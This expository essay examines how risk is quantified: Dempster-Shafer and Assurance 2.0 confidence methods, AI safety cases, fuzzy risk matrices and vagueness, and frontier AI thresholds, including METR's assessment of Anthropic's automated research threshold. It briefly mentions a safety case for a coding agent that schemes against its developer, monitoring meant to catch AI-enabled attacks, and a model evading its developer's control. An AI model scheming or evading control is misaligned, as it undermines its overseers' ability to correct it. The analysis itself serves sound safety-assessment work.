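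In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system had 21 hazards, with reasonably good evidence that engineers had dealt with each. A method based on Dempster-Shafer theory gave the main claim a score of 0.801 for sufficient support. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. An engineer could make the system look safe or unsafe just by changing how finely the report divides its hazards.

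In another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. It makes little sense to be 86% sure that a system is safe if you are almost certain that the list of its hazards is incomplete.

Proving that a method is worse on average than an expert's unaided judgement would take controlled experiments or historical studies, not just counterexamples. The developers of these methods had done very little of either kind of study. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment with 31 students and one survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of the methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

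Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, try to avoid these failures by separating logic from probability. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and check that the argument is logically sound. They calculate confidence only after they have resolved the defeaters or accepted any remaining risk as negligible. In the case with 21 hazards, reviewers would stop at the worthless evidence before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster-Shafer methods work poorly for safety arguments because people use them to assess soundness, objections and strength all at once.

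Bloomfield and Rushby's new method also multiplies confidence in the main argument by confidence in its conditions. If confidence is 90% in the argument about known hazards and 85% in the completeness of the list, the result is 76.5%, which is easier to accept than the 89% from the method that Graydon and Holloway criticised. The new method is still somewhat sensitive to how an engineer divides the claims. One claim at 95% and another at 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since each of the ten claims would have less evidence behind it and should get a lower figure. That is a fair reply if assessors do lower the figures, which the formula does not require.

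### What AI safety cases do instead

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyberattacks. They examined one small part of the argument, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim rested on seven judgements, including how quickly monitoring would notice the attack. If the judgements are independent and all must be right, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each judgement. Reaching 95% requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95.

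With more ordinary figures, such as 60% confidence in the evidence about monitoring, the product came to only 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each judgement, gave zero. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both, no longer recommend them for general use. Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful, because estimating the numbers helped show which doubts mattered most.

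Most work on AI safety cases avoids such calculations. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that the vast majority of analyses are qualitative. They accept qualitative reasoning but criticise the literature for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They argue that aviation engineers justify an aircraft's safety by their decisions throughout its design as well as by test results. An AI safety case would likewise include evidence about training and post-release monitoring. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends supporting some claims with statistical evidence and others with logical deduction or analogy.

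Herd and colleagues continue to develop numerical methods, and they keep ignorance separate from disbelief. They calculate an opinion from $r$ pieces of evidence for a claim and $s$ against it:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 successes, belief rises to 0.98 and uncertainty falls to 0.02. The method also attaches an opinion to each step of the argument, so a reviewer can accept the test results and still doubt that they support the claim. This doubt is often the important one for AI, because a model may behave differently outside a test. More successes in the same test would not remove it.

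The hardest cases are those where nobody knows what to look for. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 both to an AI coding agent that schemes against its developer and to a future superintelligence. The coding agent's possible harms are much easier to list and prevent. Barrett and colleagues met a similar difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring to catch them. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers who doubt the monitoring should assess the remaining risk, but they would have to estimate how likely and how harmful the unknown attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might do better to argue that people could withstand and recover from an unforeseen attack.

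## Does fuzzy logic make vague risk categories rigorous?

Fuzzy logic is a set of methods for calculating with borderline cases, such as when an assessor knows that an incident killed exactly 100 people but can't say whether it was a catastrophe. Probability ranges and Belief values don't help with this, because they describe uncertainty about whether an event will happen. In the 1980s, safety engineers proposed using fuzzy logic for risk assessment, and a few researchers now apply it to AI.

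### Degrees of membership

An ordinary set either contains something or does not. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Lotfi Zadeh (1965) replaced this yes-or-no answer with a membership function, which gives each thing a number from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs. For example, he gave 10 a membership of 0.2 in the class of numbers "much greater than 1", 100 a membership of 0.95 and 500 a membership of 1. He called such a description "precise, albeit subjective". An analyst could define "catastrophe" in the same way, with a membership of 0 for no deaths, 0.3 for 100 deaths and 1 for 10,000.

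Zadeh also gave rules for "not", "and" and "or":

$$f_{\text{not }A} = 1 - f_A \qquad f_{A\text{ and }B} = \min(f_A, f_B) \qquad f_{A\text{ or }B} = \max(f_A, f_B)$$

If an incident has a membership of 0.3 in "catastrophe" and 0.8 in "preventable", its membership in "preventable catastrophe" is 0.3, because Zadeh's rules take the lower value for "and" and the higher value for "or". He compared the rules to sieves whose holes are as large as the membership values. If one sieve sits below another, only what fits the finer mesh gets through both, and if they are side by side, anything that fits the coarser mesh gets through.

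### A fuzzy risk matrix, step by step

In *Potential Applications of Fuzzy Sets in Industrial Safety Engineering* (revised 1985), Karwowski and Mital proposed deriving risk from verbal ratings of a hazard's likelihood, exposure and consequences. They regarded the imprecision of these ratings as fuzziness rather than randomness. A recent example outside AI, *Assessing Climate Transition Risks in the Colombian Processed Food Sector* (Pérez-Pérez, Isaza Gómez and colleagues, 2024), uses 25 if-then rules to combine five levels of likelihood with five levels of impact.

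The method is easier to follow on the earlier two-by-two matrix, where both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. That matrix rates risk A "low" because its likelihood and severity are both 0.49, and risk B "high" because both are 0.51.

To fuzzify the inputs, suppose membership in "low" is 1 up to 0.4 and then falls linearly to 0 at 0.6, while membership in "high" rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the same interval. A value of 0.49 then has a membership of 0.55 in "low" and 0.45 in "high". A value of 0.51 has a membership of 0.45 in "low" and 0.55 in "high".

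Each rule applies as strongly as its weakest condition, because "and" takes the minimum. Two rules lead to "medium", and "medium" gets the strength of the stronger one.

| Rule | Strength for A | Strength for B |
|---|---|---|
| If likelihood and severity are both low, risk is low | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| If one is low and the other is high, risk is medium | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| If both are high, risk is high | 0.45 | 0.55 |

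The three risk levels are also fuzzy sets, on a scale from 0 to 100. In this example, membership in "low" is full up to 20 and falls to zero at 40. Membership in "medium" rises from zero at 20 to full at 40, stays full until 60 and falls to zero at 80. Membership in "high" rises from zero at 60 to full at 80 and stays full after that. To combine the results, the analyst graphs the three sets, cuts off the top of each shape at the strength of its rule, and takes the maximum of the three at every point.

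**Reduce the result to one number.** The usual choice is the centroid, the point on the scale where the combined shape would balance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\int r\,\mu(r)\,dr}{\int \mu(r)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is a position on the scale and $\mu(r)$ is the height of the combined shape there. Risk A scores 47.8 and risk B scores 52.2, so a difference of about four points replaces the sudden jump from "low" to "high".

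### How much the score depends on the analyst's choices

The analyst has to choose the membership functions, and the score can change a lot with the choice. If the analyst narrows the overlap between "low" and "high" to the range from 0.48 to 0.52, a value of 0.49 has a membership of 0.75 in "low" and 0.25 in "high". The analyst could also replace the centroid with the mean of maximum, a common method that takes the middle of the highest part of the combined shape.

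| Overlap between "low" and "high" | Method for the final number | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Centroid | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | Centroid | 36.9 | 63.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Mean of maximum | 14.5 | 85.5 |

Every row uses the same risks. The mean of maximum brings back the sudden jump. With the centroid, even a risk with a likelihood and severity of 1 scores only 84.4, because the balance point of "high" lies inside the shape rather than at its end.

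A smooth score can also put risks in the wrong order. The ordinary matrix ranked a risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 above a much larger one with 0.45 on both axes. The fuzzy matrix, with the wider overlap and the centroid, still scores the smaller risk higher, at 39.1 against 36.9. It uses the same rules as the cells of the original matrix, and these rules are mainly responsible for the reversal.

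In the Colombian study, experts at a food company assigned a risk level to each of the 25 combinations of likelihood and impact. They rated the lowest likelihood with the highest impact "medium". An assessor who applied that rule to a rare AI disaster would get roughly "medium", however smoothly the categories overlapped.

Fuzzy logic therefore makes the calculation exact and repeatable, but not the judgements that go into it. Pérez-Pérez and colleagues compared ten other ranking methods and found that they often ordered the company's risks differently. To protect confidential answers, they generated their data from distributions that imitated the experts' replies. The study can show how the company's experts see its risks, but not whether the highest-scoring risks later cost the most. Fakhravar's (2020) review of the field, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Risk Assessment Using Fuzzy Theory*,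 reports that studies have neglected validating fuzzy decision models.

### Membership and probability

A membership of 0.3 in "catastrophe" doesn't mean a 30% chance of a catastrophe. An incident that has already killed 100 people has a probability of 1, but its membership in "catastrophe" can still be 0.3. Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature". Lindley argued that forecasts should obey the rules of probability, so his argument applies to membership values only if someone uses them as forecasts.

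Many statements about risk involve both chance and vagueness. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh gives the example "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are fuzzy. He argues that conventional probability can't express such statements well. For cases where the outcomes have ordinary probabilities and only the category is vague, he had already defined the probability of a fuzzy event, in *Probability measures of fuzzy events* (1968). It is the average membership, weighted by probability:

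$$P(A) = \sum_x f_A(x)\,p(x)$$

Suppose a system could cause 0, 100 or 10,000 deaths.

| Deaths | Probability | Membership in "catastrophe" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |

The probability of a catastrophe is the sum of the products, 4.4%. This lies between the probabilities under two sharp definitions of "catastrophe", which are 2% for 10,000 deaths and 10% for at least 100.

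Readers can easily misread the 0.044 if nobody publishes the table behind it. A system with a 14.7% chance of causing 100 deaths and no chance of anything worse also gets about 0.044, but its expected death toll is about 15, compared with 208 for the system in the table. Membership can't go above 1, so the figure would stay at 0.044 even if the worst outcome were ten million deaths instead of 10,000.

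### Fuzzy methods applied to AI

Fuzzy scoring seems to be rare in AI evaluation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) lists fuzzy probabilities among methods that others have suggested, and Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks into levels with sharp boundaries. Two recent projects, however, have tested fuzzy rules, one for a robot's decisions and one for legal categories.

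Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, consider a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. It uses fuzzy rules to turn two ratings from 0 to 10, for the severity of the patient's illness and for the patient's mental condition, into an estimate of the risk of physical harm. Each rule has a certainty factor, a number for how much the experts trust it.

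Dyoub and Lisi first checked the rules for structural mistakes. They converted the rules into a Petri net, a type of diagram that lets a computer trace which rules can lead to which conclusions, and found no missing, circular or redundant rules. This check can't show that the rules are right, so they also compared the robot's rules with a reference model based on medical experts' views. They found that the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine.

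Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and ran two numerical tests. In one, the patient's condition had a membership of 0.9 in "high" severity and 0.8 in "bad" mental condition. With a certainty factor of 0.9 for the rule, the strength of "high risk" was min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the experts' minimum of 0.70. In the other test, "try again later" should also have exceeded 0.70 but reached only 0.64, so the model failed. (Multiplying by the last rule's certainty factor, as the method requires, would have lowered the result to about 0.51.) The tests measure agreement with experts on two invented cases, not whether patients would do better. The experts' minimum of 0.70 is also a sharp cutoff, which Dyoub and Lisi designed the system to avoid.

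The other project concerns the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk categories. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk under the Act. In *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification*, Laabs (2026) turned parts of the Act into 14 rules, each requiring several conditions at once, and compared three ways of calculating "and" on 1,035 descriptions of AI systems. Each description came with a confidence value from 0 to 1 for every condition. The program combined the values for each rule's conditions and applied the rule if the result was above 0.5.

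| Rule for "a and b" | Formula | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on 80 borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 78.5% | 25% |
| Product | a × b | 81.2% | 35% |
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 84.5% | 85% |

One borderline case is a traffic management system with an emergency override. The confidence values are 0.93 that it is critical infrastructure, 0.88 that it is a safety component and 0.61 that it makes decisions autonomously. The minimum is 0.61, so under that rule the system counts as high-risk. The product is 0.499 and the Łukasiewicz result is 0.42, so under either of those rules it counts as minimal-risk. Under the product rule, an increase of about 0.001 in the score would change the system's legal category.

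Accuracy here means agreement with labels that Laabs assigned without independent legal review. This matters most for the borderline cases, which Laabs defines as those where expert judgement is contested. Matching one person's labels on 85% of them doesn't show that the minimum is the right formula. Laabs acknowledges the problem and plans to have two lawyers label a sample. He also concludes that gaps in the 14 rules caused more errors than the choice of formula.

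Laabs says his values represent uncertainty about whether a condition holds, and that a system never partly satisfies the law. If so, the values are not degrees of membership in a vague category, and ordinary probability already covers the case. If the three values are probabilities and the conditions are independent, the chance that all the conditions hold is 0.499. If the conditions are dependent, the chance could be as low as 0.42 or as high as 0.61, which are the results of the other two formulas. On this reading, the choice between formulas is a factual question about whether the conditions tend to occur together, although Laabs treats it as a question of legal interpretation.

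### What a membership of 0.3 means

Anyone can check a forecaster's "30%" against the outcomes of enough comparable events. But if one analyst gives 100 deaths a membership of 0.3 in "catastrophe" and another gives it 0.6, no future event will show who is right. Yet choosing 0.6 over 0.3 raises the probability of the fuzzy event from 0.044 to 0.068.

A survey can give the number a meaning. If 30 out of 100 people call an incident with 100 deaths a catastrophe, its membership is 0.3, and another researcher can repeat the survey to check. The 0.044 is then the chance that a randomly chosen person from the survey would call the outcome a catastrophe.

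It is less clear that this share measures a *degree* of catastrophe. All 100 people might consider the incident borderline and answer yes or no only because the survey forced them to. A researcher could ask for ratings instead. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness*, argues that prototype theory, in which people compare a case with their idea of a typical one, can explain intuitions about degrees of membership, which suggests that ratings would measure something real in people's thinking. But a case can be atypical without being borderline. If an AI system slowly corrupted a country's medical records and thousands of people died over several years, that would clearly be a catastrophe, though an unusual one.

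Survey results also don't always follow the minimum rule. Suppose half the respondents call an incident "severe" and half call it "irreversible". If they are the same people, half the respondents call it both, but if they are different people, nobody does. The minimum rule gives 0.5 in either case. Defining membership by survey therefore gives the inputs of a fuzzy matrix a clear meaning but doesn't justify how the matrix combines them.

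### Related claims

The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, made a similar objection to any theory that calculates a compound statement's degree of truth only from those of its parts. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, so that "it is pink" and "it is red" are each true to degree 0.5. "It is red and it is red" should also be true to degree 0.5, since it only repeats "it is red". But "it is pink and it is red" seems plainly false, because nothing is both at once. Both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5, so no formula can give them different degrees. The minimum gives 0.5 for both, and the Łukasiewicz formula gives 0 for both.

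The rule for "or" has a similar problem. An assessor might be unwilling to call a harm either "severe" or "moderate", but quite willing to call it "severe or moderate". If each description has a degree of 0.5, the maximum rule gives the combination 0.5 too, so it counts as no truer than either description alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a man who is "tall or of average height".

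Dorothy Edgington, another philosopher, keeps the degrees but changes the rules. She uses "verity" for a statement's closeness to clear truth, and assumes that verities behave mathematically like probabilities:

$$v(A \text{ and } B) = v(A) \times v(B \text{ given } A)$$

If the blob counts as red, the verity of its being pink is 0, so "pink and red" gets 0. "Red and red" gets 0.5, as it should. If "severe" and "moderate" exclude each other, the verity of "severe or moderate" is the sum of their verities, which is 1 here. Her approach also handles the sorites argument about novices. If each of 900 steps falls short of clear truth by 1/900, the shortfalls can add up to 1, so the conclusion can be clearly false even though every step is almost true.

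Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They propose that verities derive from how our concepts relate to each other, and argue that this makes it plausible that verities behave like probabilities. *Verities and truth-values* rejects Edgington's suggestion that verities and ordinary true-or-false logic are compatible descriptions of the same thing.

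Defenders of the minimum and maximum can question the intuitions behind Fine's argument. In some experiments, people readily accepted statements such as "he is tall and he isn't tall" about borderline cases, so a degree of 0.5 may not be as absurd as it looks. The objection is also weaker against a fuzzy risk matrix, because "and" normally connects likelihood with severity, which don't exclude each other. The minimum ignores everything except the weakest condition, so the rule for "high" risk applies as strongly to a risk with memberships of 1 and 0.5 in "high" as to one with 0.5 and 0.5. But the other rules partly make up for this. In the example matrix with the wider overlap, a risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.5 scores 62.4, while one with 0.5 for both scores 50.

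### Exact numbers for inexact words

If "catastrophe" has no sharp edge, it is strange to say that an incident is a catastrophe to degree 0.3 and not 0.31. A membership function seems to replace the one artificial line of a yes-or-no definition with infinitely many. As the philosopher Mark Sainsbury put it, "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Zadeh's suggestion that an analyst could choose two cut-offs replaces one sharp line with two. Things above the upper cut-off belong to the set, things below the lower one do not, and things in between have an indeterminate status.

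The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible reply, which is that an exact membership function could be a useful model of a vague word even if no exact degree is correct. In the same way, a polygon with enough sides is a close model of a circle, though a straight line or a triangle is a poor one. A model of this kind needs to get the general shape right. Williams (2011) explains that, for the philosopher Nicholas Smith, a word is vague if things that are very similar in the relevant respects are also very similar in how true it is to apply the word to them. On this definition, an incident with 101 deaths should be almost exactly as much of a catastrophe as one with 100. A smooth membership function gives the two incidents nearly the same degree, whereas a sharp threshold at 101 deaths counts only the first as a catastrophe.

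Smith also accepts that a vague statement need not have a unique meaning, so several membership functions can be equally acceptable. An assessor can therefore calculate the score with each function that seems reasonable and publish the range. In the example, Risk A would score from 36.9 to 47.8 with the two overlaps and the centroid. The range is more informative than either figure alone, but its ends are still exact figures that depend on which functions the assessor considered reasonable.

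## Does a decision about a model need a precise threshold?

Risk comes in degrees, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model, and on what terms. Most large AI companies prepare for this decision by setting thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they must act. Some thresholds use only words, and others include exact numbers. A 2026 dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds shows that a number doesn't always settle the matter.

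### Capability levels, test scores and limits on risk

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is at the High level if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and at the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI gives rough figures for "severe harm", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but no general figure for how much a model must add before it "amplifies" a pathway. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels similarly describe abilities that could heighten the risk of severe harm if the company added no safeguards.

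Anthropic also describes its thresholds in words, but narrows some of them with examples. One threshold covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that there might be hundreds of such experts, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These details remove some borderline cases, but an assessor still has to judge whether a model can "functionally substitute" for an expert.

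A numerical cut-off is easier to apply than a vague one. Anthropic's original testing method included a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed often.

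Nuclear and aviation regulators set limits on the risk itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. On large airliners, failures that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which under official guidance means about one in a billion per flight hour. One aircraft would take more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts.

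An AI developer could promise to keep the chance of a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year, but it has no comparable failure rates from which to calculate that chance. If reasonable estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the developer can't apply the limit until it also specifies which end of the range to compare with it.

| Type of threshold | Example | What an assessor has to find out | Main weakness |
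|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level in words | The model can "significantly help" novices | Whether the model fits the description | Assessors can disagree about the same facts |
| Test cut-off | A score of 85% | The score | The test may not measure the danger |
| Limit on risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | The probability of harm | The estimates for AI are very uncertain |

### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

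Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development combines words with numbers. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models, which speed up the work further, so that dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, a company can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

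- Anthropic observes or expects at least double the rate of progress it would expect without significant contributions from AI.
- The rate is also at least double the fastest it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose "effective" computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, normally grows 9-fold in a year. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

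The invented cases below show why the policy needs both comparisons. A pace of 1 means the fastest past pace reached without much help from AI.

| Case | Pace without AI | Actual pace | Double the expected pace? | Double the past pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| More computing power doubles the pace | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| AI doubles the pace | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

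Only the last case can meet the threshold. Anthropic revised the wording in July partly to exclude cases like the first, because a steady pace is weak evidence that progress will accelerate. It had already revised the threshold in April, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From "not yet" to "met"

By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored too high on its research tests for the tests to be informative. According to METR, the company's judgement about automated research was therefore based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

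The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

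METR published its findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. It also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report and the policy and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

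Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in a new filing that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in a report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

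### Wording, measurement and evidence

In August, METR and Anthropic disagreed mostly about how to describe nearly the same result. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate.

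The policy also doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. In 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 wording, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic "determines" that one of the conditions holds, so on a natural reading doubt now counts against stronger safeguards.

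The question a company asks about a threshold matters a great deal when the estimate is close to it. METR's best public estimate of the acceleration, based on an index of test scores, is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating these figures as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. A company that has to act only if it has probably crossed the threshold would not have to act on this estimate, but one that has to act unless it can rule out having crossed it would.

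A developer can make the decision without settling the question. Let $p$ be the probability that it has crossed the threshold, $F$ the cost of acting unnecessarily and $M$ the cost of failing to act when it should. Acting has the lower expected cost if

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If failing to act would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever $p$ is above 10%. When $p$ is 40%, it should act if failing to act would be more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody knows this ratio exactly, but a developer that published a rough estimate would make its decisions easier to predict.

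The word "expect" explains much of the change in November, because it allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met before observing a doubling. That is useful for an early warning. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and two companies with the same data could declare the threshold met on different dates because one is more optimistic about its next model.

Other differences came from measurement. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Comparing rates on an index assumes that its points are equally spaced.

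METR's comparison also differs slightly from the policy's, because METR uses the past pace as its baseline and the policy uses the pace expected without AI. METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, a company moving at twice its past pace would have moved at 1.2 times that pace without AI, so its pace is only about 1.7 times what it would have been. At three times the past pace, the top of METR's range, the ratio is about 2.1, which meets the policy's requirement of doubling. So even someone who accepts METR's central figures could reasonably deny that Anthropic had met the condition on *observed* progress.

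Outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Some of the public evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because individual speedups don't translate directly into the same speedup for the whole company.

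Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Better wording would clarify the disagreement about the pace, but it would not help a member of the public decide who is right.

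### What happens after a crossing

A precise threshold is of limited use if the response to it is open-ended. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research, it must have an outside reviewer examine any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model. It also plans ambitious security projects, and wants to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them.

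Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet this standard if competitors don't. It commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it clearly has a significant lead and can't yet make the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. A more precise measurement of the acceleration wouldn't help him predict what Anthropic will do.

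### Definitions in law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. The law sets exact thresholds for severity but doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so "foreseeable and material" remains vague.

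Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses legal definitions in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California law but would fall far short of Anthropic's examples. So when the company rates catastrophic risk as "low", readers can't assume it also thinks an attack of that size is unlikely.

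A numerical threshold can also miss serious harm. A thousand separate incidents with ten deaths each would kill 10,000 people, but none would count under SB 53. An assessor who uses the plain meaning instead can consider the total.

The European Union's AI Act uses a precise threshold mainly to decide which models need attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. Under the Code, they must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, allow a safety margin and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they choose the tiers and the standard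 of acceptability themselves.

SB 53 likewise requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), violating one can lead to a fine of up to $1 million, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since it is harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

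### Companies rarely say how much risk they accept

Stelling and colleagues, who work with SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so gaps in the science don't fully explain the low scores.

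Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. They want companies to connect the tolerance to pairs of thresholds. For example, if a model exceeds a set level on a test of dangerous capabilities, its safeguards must reach a set level on a test of how well they work. If they can't, the company should pause.

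The scores measure what companies have written down, not how well they manage risk in practice, and scoring involved subjective judgement. They also predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The finding about risk tolerance still fits Anthropic fairly well, since the new policy sets no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### Exact rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write, because someone has to settle the details in advance, while standards take more work to apply. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation comes up often. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and each new model differs from the last, which favours standards.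 But the details of a standard are settled in later decisions, and it would be unacceptable to wait for a catastrophe before settling them.

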